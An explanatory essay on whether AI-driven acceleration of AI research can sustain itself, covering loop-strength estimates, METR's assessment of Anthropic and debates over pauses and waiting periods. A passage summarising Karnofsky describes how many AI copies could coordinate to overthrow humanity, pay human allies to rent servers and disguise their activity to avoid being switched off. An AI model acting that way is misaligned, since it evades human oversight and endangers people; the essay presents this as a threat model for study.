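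The remaining quantity is how much one extra point on the index raises research effort. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the loop strength to exceed 1. At exactly that value, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1 percent, and that extra effort eventually produces another 1 percent gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

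To see how close the company is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model gave no clear productivity benefit, and note that Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. More exactly, the rate is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.0866, so the loop strength is 1 × 0.0866 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

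A loop strength of 0.56 means that each improvement eventually leads to another that is slightly more than half as large. This feedback is strong compared with that of most technologies, but progress would still slow if the number of staff and chips stopped growing.

### How much the answer could change

Every input to this calculation is uncertain, and some plausible values put the loop above the threshold. The table keeps the 9 percent figure and the tripling of research effort, and changes only the estimate of how fast algorithms have improved. All the estimates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two lowest cover only pretraining, at small and large scales, and the two highest cover the whole process of building a model.

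| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold, but companies don't publish how they divide their research spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than 1 and the loop is weaker.

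The fourfold uplift is probably too high, because engineers estimated it themselves. It also comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one at the end of the 16-point comparison. Even if a company's staff work four times as fast, its research effort grows less than fourfold, because experiments still need chips. If labour and chips count equally, research effort doubles and the loop strength falls to 0.28.

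The average over 16 points also doesn't show any recent change. Suppose the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive, and the next six raised that to four times. Each of those six points would have added nearly 18 percent, enough to put the loop above the threshold today even though the average is well below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

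The assumption that algorithms and chips are interchangeable is doubtful too. Recent evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. As an extreme case, suppose a company has 100 units of training compute, and better algorithms help only until their quality also reaches 100. Raising quality from 50 to 100 then doubles the model's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company buys more chips. An automated research team could produce many excellent ideas that no company has enough chips to use. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need more chips.

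Naam's estimate that the loop must become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself implies a loop strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, which is lower than the paper's own calibration. Another method in the paper can produce the same range. Suppose each extra point on the index has the same effect as having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the old quality, as older data suggest, and running AI researchers takes a tenth of the research budget. One point then raises total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent, which corresponds to that range.

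By this method, the loop could not reach 1 until companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests the share can rise quickly, though half looked a long way off when agents were a minor expense. The difference between 0.1 and 0.56 comes mainly from the two ways of estimating how much AI helps with research. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so neither number is very reliable.

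### Revenue as a feedback loop

Companies earn revenue from better models and spend it on more chips and data, which creates a slower feedback loop. In principle, this loop could accelerate AI even if nobody found another algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. The current growth in chips therefore depends heavily on what investors expect.

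Nationally, the money loop looks weak so far. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition can also slow the loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

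According to Cunningham and colleagues, whether progress in algorithms can sustain its own acceleration depends on AI's narrow capabilities, the ones that help improve AI itself, and not on its broad ones. This progress could therefore keep accelerating while AI became only slowly more useful to a hospital, for example.

Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves it. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12 months, 9 months and just under 7 months. If they raise broad capability by 8 points, then 4, then 2, its rate of improvement falls from 0.67 points a month to 0.44 and then 0.30. Customers would see progress slow even as the company's researchers saw efficiency gains accelerate rapidly. This could happen if broad abilities needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace.

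The division is a simplification. Results are easy to check in much of mathematics and software, as well as in AI research, so an acceleration limited to such tasks would still be worth a lot of money. The record so far fits this pattern, since AI has produced theorems much faster than it has improved ordinary office work.

Even narrow progress may come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves that process's computing needs three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The first halving makes training 33 percent more efficient, the second 20 percent and the third 11 percent. AI can never more than double the overall efficiency unless it also improves the other process.

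Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where testing takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures. Some of the easy targets, such as kernels, also have limited room for improvement. Early progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it. Progress could speed up again later if AI learned to help with whatever had been slowing it. So one can't tell from a year of very fast progress how long that pace will last.

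### Whether narrow gains spread

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest argument that narrow gains will stay narrow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to keep improving on benchmarks without improving as much at running a company or designing a drone for the front line.

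Reed's main premise is that a model gets good at what it can practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of working code, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning those jobs from text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed gives the example of Claude, which can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but plays it rather badly.

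Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented methods that learn from far fewer examples, as people often reply they could, those methods wouldn't help with tasks that have no examples at all. Simulations have a similar problem, because somebody must know what success looks like to build one. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. Some information, such as what customers will choose when they see a product, doesn't exist before the product reaches the market. Reed concludes that AI companies will need to deploy their models across the economy, or build parts of that economy themselves, before the models can become superintelligent in most fields.

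In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion starts from a similar view of how models learn, but expects AI agents to build more and more of the practice environments that models need, occupation by occupation. If that works, agents would use the narrow skill of programming to produce training material for broader skills, and experts' time would limit progress instead of engineers' time.

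The two essays disagree most about whether an expert can put enough of a job into a set of documents and grading rules. That seems likely for preparing a tax return, because the rules are public, the inputs are documents, and an adviser can say which answers are wrong. It seems very unlikely for running for office or launching a product, because the people who would write the grading rules don't know in advance what works. Most office jobs include both kinds of work, so agents may learn the part that can be written down fairly quickly and the rest only by doing the job.

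Reed also applies the argument to learning methods, claiming that an automated researcher couldn't tell which method learns best without a varied set of real problems. The environments companies already buy weaken this point. A company with thousands of them could develop a method on accounting and law tasks, then test it on nursing tasks the method had never seen. Success would be good evidence of general learning, at least for the kinds of work such environments can represent.

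Patel's observation that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems and still couldn't do a video editor's job fits Reed's account. Superintelligence is still possible under that account, but would take longer to arrive. If deployment supplies the missing practice, each company that uses AI for real work also helps train it, so the period of large practical gains leads to more general AI. Reed expects the world to look very different within 50 years.

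### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most public evidence about the loop's strength came from the companies' own statements. METR then published an outside assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

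The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

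When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Which estimate is right matters a great deal, because a 1.4-fold acceleration adds less than half as much speed as a 1.9-fold one.

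The shape of the acceleration is also unclear. Mowshowitz points out that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the old pace before and after it. Including recent internal models makes that reading harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

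METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there. If METR's estimate is right, the acceleration comes mostly from AI helping to build AI, with people still involved in the most important steps.

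Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and calculating the loop strength requires both. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not end the argument.

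Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These are reasons for some caution, but METR disclosed them itself and reached less reassuring conclusions than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

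The most important limit is that this evidence concerns "well-specified tasks", such as benchmarks with clear answers. The division between narrow and broad capability predicts the fastest progress on these tasks. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR considers the link to broader, real-world ability uncertain. Its assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up work on narrow capabilities, but weak evidence about whether a general assistant or an automated accountant is improving twice as fast.

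### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's own figures provide a rough check on how much its staff have sped up. In the second quarter of 2026, the average code contributor there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only the coding, and researchers then divide their time to get the most research done. How much research speeds up overall may depend on how easily extra code can substitute for other work, which nobody knows. The table shows three cases that each produce exactly eight times as much code.

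| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in research overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could have produced so much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The result would be higher if AI also helped with reading and planning.

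The weakness of this estimate is that it counts lines of code, and AI tends to write longer programs than people do for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Adjusting for that range lowers the middle estimate from 2.8 to between 2.6 and 1.8. People also use AI to write programs they would not have written by hand, and some of these are nearly worthless. If Anthropic's new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what would remain after trimming adds nothing to research, researchers are only about 1.6 times as fast. That half could include new features for customers, which may still earn money.

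Making researchers two or three times faster would not double the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to show why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute did not grow faster. To double the overall pace, algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up needed grows over time. Cotra puts it at about ten times today, with a lot of uncertainty,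 and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

On the same assumptions, the 2.8-fold speed-up implied by the code would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast, and capability as a whole 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate when it included all developers, but well short of a doubling. The difference may be real, since the code figure covers only coding, and only up to June 2026. Part of the measured doubling may also come from something other than AI, or from the choice of benchmarks. The staff reports aren't reliable enough to show which explanation is right, because METR's trial found that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

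### How progress can speed up without sustaining itself

METR's doubling is consistent with a loop strength of 0.56, because a loop strength below 1 still multiplies whatever progress people and chips produce.

Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would raise Anthropic's models by 8 points a year on the capabilities index. With a loop strength of 0.5, the yearly gain settles at 16 points, twice what it would be without AI's help. But if the company stopped adding staff and chips, it would lose the 8 points a year that came from that growth, and the yearly gain from AI's help would gradually shrink toward zero.

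A steady loop of strength k multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k). The table shows the values of k that METR's estimates imply if AI caused all of the acceleration, AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, and the pace has already settled.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Loop strength that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.09 |
| 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| 2.9 times | 0.66 |

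Every estimate in METR's range is compatible with a feedback loop below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 would imply a pace 2.3 times as fast as without AI, well within the uncertainty of METR's figure. Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 would imply only 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's assessment, published after Naam's essay, is evidence against the lower half of his range unless something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

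A loop above 1 could also produce a doubling, then keep accelerating. The table applies only if the pace has settled. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which faster researchers build better AI that speeds them up further, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

Cotra's point about easy ideas applies in either case. If the loop is below the threshold, growing supplies of chips and people keep improving the models, which speed up research enough to maintain the faster pace. The staff's reported speed-up could therefore rise every year without progress accelerating any further, so a jump from four times to twelve is not by itself a sign of an explosion.

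Some of the recent acceleration may also come from a change that companies can make only once. If the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for coding agents grew 100-fold, it started at 1 percent or less and can't grow that much again, because a share can't pass 100 percent. Anthropic may have made a similar shift. Moving chips from ordinary experiments to running AI researchers could raise the pace for a year or two, but then the company would again depend on buying more chips or building better models.

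The most useful missing number is how much each new model adds to research compared with the one before. At the paper's threshold of 15 percent a point, research effort would triple over about seven points on the index. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift also tripled, from fourfold in the spring to about twelvefold by November. If those reports measured research effort and the company's internal models gained fewer than seven points in between, the loop would already be above the threshold. If labour is only half of research effort, a threefold speed-up in labour multiplies effort by about 1.7, and the loop would be above the threshold only if the models gained fewer than four points.

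Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to run a randomised trial measuring how much extra capability raises productivity. Anthropic could do this by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing the research they complete.

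## Whether practical gains make the debate about superintelligence more or less urgent

Nobody has run such a trial, and estimates of the loop strength still range from about 0.1 to more than 1. Companies and governments have to decide how much attention to give superintelligence without knowing the true value. Among people who agree that ordinary AI will bring large practical gains, some think superintelligence can wait, some think it has become more pressing, and some think the gains are mostly irrelevant to how urgent it is.

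### Time to learn

If AI does most of its good and harm as an ordinary tool, lawmakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on ordinary problems, such as job losses, criminal misuse, and how hospitals and courts will have to reorganise around the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology leads to this conclusion, since they expect adaptation to take decades.

The stronger half of the argument concerns how much time governments would have to respond. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. One, which includes many economists, doesn't expect AI to speed up AI research much. It still expects enormous change, but over 5 to 20 years, because the change would depend on building chips and robots. In 20 years, a government could pass a law, see how companies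 got around it, and rewrite it several times. The other camp expects the decisive stage to take 3 to 12 months, which could fit between two elections.

Slow change has its own danger, which the article calls gradual disempowerment. People would lose influence bit by bit as AI took over more of the work and decisions. But they would at least have a chance to notice a problem that grows over 15 years.

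Legislatures can't count on noticing early when AI research speeds up, because even the companies doing it can miss the change. Anthropic is better placed than anyone to see this in its own research. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's share prospectus, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to spot in time a large rise in the speed of its research, and that this could happen again.

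Extra time might not make the problem easier. The 80,000 Hours article says it is quite likely that progress slows after 2028, that AI stays bad at long-term planning for some years, and that a fast feedback loop doesn't start until the 2030s. Society would have longer to prepare, but by then the world might be in more intense conflict and have far more robots for AI systems to control.

Someone who stops worrying about superintelligence might reasonably leave AI altogether rather than work on its everyday harms. Holden Karnofsky spent much of his career on helping people in poor countries before turning to AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he calls mass unemployment and AI propaganda real concerns, but writes that if they were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working on poverty. He thinks civilisation is robust enough to get through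 such troubles.

### Odds and lead time

Another measure of urgency is how likely a self-sustaining acceleration is to begin before people are ready for it. That depends on the chance that it starts in a given year and on how many years preparation takes. This table uses invented numbers and a constant yearly chance.

| Chance each year that the acceleration starts | Chance of being caught out if preparation takes 3 years | If preparation takes 10 years |
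|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 7% | 20% | 52% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |

Someone who puts the yearly chance at 7 percent but thinks preparation takes ten years has slightly more reason to hurry than someone who puts it at 20 percent and thinks preparation takes three. So two people can agree completely about the technology but disagree about urgency because one trusts governments to prepare faster.

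Practical gains aren't in the table, so they matter only if they change one of its two inputs, and they may not change the yearly chance much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we start with a 20 percent chance that a self-sustaining acceleration will begin within the time we need. Suppose also that we would see large practical gains by now in 90 percent of the cases where it will begin and in 80 percent of the cases where it won't. After seeing such gains, we should raise our estimate to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 22 percent, which gives us little reason to change plans.

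By comparison, a measurement could track how much each new model speeds up research. If a high result would appear in 80 percent of cases where the acceleration is coming and 20 percent of cases where it isn't, seeing one would raise the estimated probability of the acceleration from 20 to 50 percent.

Few people defend this position by name, but Ege Erdil's forecasts illustrate it well. In the November conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those would be impressive practical gains, but his median date for full automation is still 2040.

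The result of this calculation depends heavily on the 90 and 80 percent figures. If the chance of large gains with no acceleration coming were 30 percent instead of 80, the same evidence would raise the estimate to 43 percent. "Practical gains" also covers very different things. Revenue from summarising contracts would probably appear whether or not acceleration is coming, but Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is much more likely if the loop is strong. It is therefore reasonable to ignore most useful AI products when judging urgency, but not those that AI companies use in their own research.

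### Danger short of superintelligence

The case for more urgency has several parts, and they don't all need superintelligence.

The simplest link between practical gains and superintelligence is money, because a firm that buys an AI accountant also helps to pay for the attempt to automate AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss because it spent so much on computing. The company has committed to $895.4 billion of computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it needs its sales to grow very fast. Its prospectus also connects those sales to self-improvement. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to automate AI research, and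 the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

The 80,000 Hours article argues that there is stronger evidence for this money loop than for the algorithmic one. Leading AI companies have increased their computing power by 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue by 4 to 5 times. When investment in chips doubled in the past, computing power rose about fivefold, because larger spending also brought better designs and economies of scale. If both patterns last, each round of spending earns more than enough to pay for a bigger one.

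The first pattern is fragile, however. At the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues report, revenue would be growing no faster than computing power, and the loop would need investors to keep filling the gap. Better algorithms also contributed to that growth, so it doesn't show how much revenue additional chips would bring in by themselves.

A second reason for urgency is that AI companies sell some of the same skills they need to improve AI. Patel agrees with critics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But if AI becomes very good at machine-learning research, Patel expects it to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce AI that is better at nearly everything.

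Patel supports this with a study done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without knowing any medicine or law, which partly answers the objection that broad progress needs experts from every field. But the study covers only pretraining, and companies buy their practice environments for later stages. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work in building general AI is defining a measure that models can't game. An automated researcher would also need to be good at that.

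Money and overlapping skills both make superintelligence more likely, but Karnofsky argues that AI could be as dangerous without it. He assumes an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but no better. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky divides the computing power used for training by what one copy needs for a year, and estimates that the developer could then run several hundred million copies for a year on the same chips. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more chips. He thinks they could overthrow humanity if they coordinated to do so, much as a hostile population of that size on another planet would be dangerous even if it could reach us only through the internet.

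Karnofsky expects most readers to reply that people could switch the machines off. He answers that AI systems could persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. He also doubts that AI systems controlled by many different parties would keep each other in check, because the outcome depends on whether they cooperate with one another against people. Warning signs might not help much, since civil wars also have them and still break out quickly.

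His figure of several hundred million looks less strange now than when he wrote. A note to the 80,000 Hours article cites an estimate that OpenAI had enough computing power in 2025 to run about seven million workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If that capacity grows two- to fourfold a year, and a human-level system needs no more computing power than GPT-5 did, OpenAI could run more than 300 million human-level workers by some point between 2028 and 2031.

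The essay explicitly sets aside the question of why AI systems would want to attack. It also assumes AI workers that can do any remote job. Several hundred million copies of a model that can't replace a video editor are not a rival civilisation, and they may all fail in the same way. The argument therefore applies to a later stage, when AI can do most office work unaided, rather than to today's practical gains. At that stage, it would be a mistake to wait for proof of superintelligence before worrying.

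William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry more about the speed of change than about an attack. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. Three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

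If progress sped up, people still wouldn't think or sleep any faster. The effect would be more like a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

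MacAskill and Moorhouse list several problems that would arise if a century of progress happened in a decade: new weapons, a small group using AI to take power, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. A superintelligence that shared human goals might help with many of these problems, but some would arise before it existed, so they reject the view that everything depends on whether superintelligence shares our goals. They expect slower progress where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. Sceptics think most of the economy is like that, and if they are right, progress would be far slower than a century in a decade.

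Robots could relieve some of those limits. At present, a country can reinvest its income in machines but not in more workers. On Erdil and Barnett's estimate of how much output depends on labour, doubling equipment without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent, while doubling both doubles output. In a standard growth model that 80,000 Hours cites, output would grow by about 30 percent a year if factories could build robots that work as well as people for less than $10,000 each. The robots would not need to be cleverer than people. A more detailed model, Epoch AI's GATE, starts when AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks. Under its default assumptions, the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15.

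The usual objection, Baumol's, is that robots may remain unable to do some tasks, or the law may reserve them for people. According to the article, though, most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that such robots won't exist. That seems right, and it means we can't use the growth models to decide whether to hurry, because they describe what would follow from an invention that nobody has yet made.

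### What people and companies did in November 2026

Patel changed position most publicly. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off, and possibly a couple of months, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reasons were the speed of progress in mathematics and signs of heavy AI use inside the laboratories. Over the summer, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents each per day to more than $7,000. That figure measures OpenAI's spending rather than its results, so it is weaker evidence than METR's assessment, which Patel also cites.

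According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, on the present course, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano wants companies to stop improving the algorithms of their leading models until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) have caught up.

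Erdil had the same public evidence but changed position much less. By Patel's summary, Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20 percent chance, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, but the two agreed that the gap was not huge and that either number is high enough to require a serious plan. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 20 percent chance of crashing, just as they would if the chance were 50 percent.

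Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI. In its prospectus of 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November, in the technical report on its newest model, it said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus the next day to say that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the technical report describes a single model and the amended prospectus describes a trend.

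The announcement is therefore a forecast, and people who already had METR's assessment learned little about the present from it. Sceptics made the familiar point to IT之家's readers that a prospectus is also an advertisement. But companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, and Anthropic listed the warning among its risks. Anthropic also said that it did not intend to let Claude design new leading models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee such oversight.

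On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision, and six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

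A six-week delay may be substantial for the race but barely change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the progress isn't lost because the company's other research continues during those weeks.

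The same model suggests that waiting periods would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the waits apply throughout the acceleration.

| Wait before a new model may help to build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
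|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and so lengthens each cycle of the loop. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, from a group that expects a fast explosion. If the loop is weak, waiting periods would cause much less delay because there would be less acceleration to interrupt.

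People's views of these steps depend mostly on how long they think preparation takes. Amodei argues that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so the world needs many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. His view belongs in the right-hand column of the invented table above.

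### What is worth doing anyway

A measure makes sense under either view of urgency if it does little harm if superintelligence is far off and a lot of good if it is near. A long pause doesn't meet the first condition. If ordinary AI can bring cheap medical and legal advice to people who now have none, a pause would leave them without it for longer.

Outside inspection of AI companies is useful whether or not their models lead to superintelligence. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks of each leading model when they begin training it or using it internally, that government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and that independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland, who wants a pause, supports all three. Testers who look for ways to misuse a model for fraud or cyberattacks are useful even if the model never improves again.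 Evaluators inside the companies could also collect data that would settle much of the argument about self-improvement, such as how much each new model contributes to research. They would need the right to publish that data, which METR mostly lacked at Anthropic.

Protecting model weights is just as easy to justify. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. This is a problem if the model is merely useful, and a much worse one if it can do AI research.

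Several of the preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Governments could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for their own staff to use AI. They could also ensure that data centres and chip-making equipment are spread across democratic countries, and that many parties have access to the best models, so that no small group can use them to seize power. Better tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice would be valuable too. Laws about the rights of digital minds or property in space are harder to defend to someone who doubts an explosion will happen, but early research on them costs very little.

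The waiting period is the hardest case to judge. During it, a company could sell its new model to hospitals and accountants but couldn't use it to help build the next one. Customers would get the benefits of each model as soon as it was ready, though later models would take longer to arrive. The rule would hurt a company more than its customers if the company followed it while rivals ignored it, which is why Amodei wants it in law and why Lifland doesn't think one country's law is enough.
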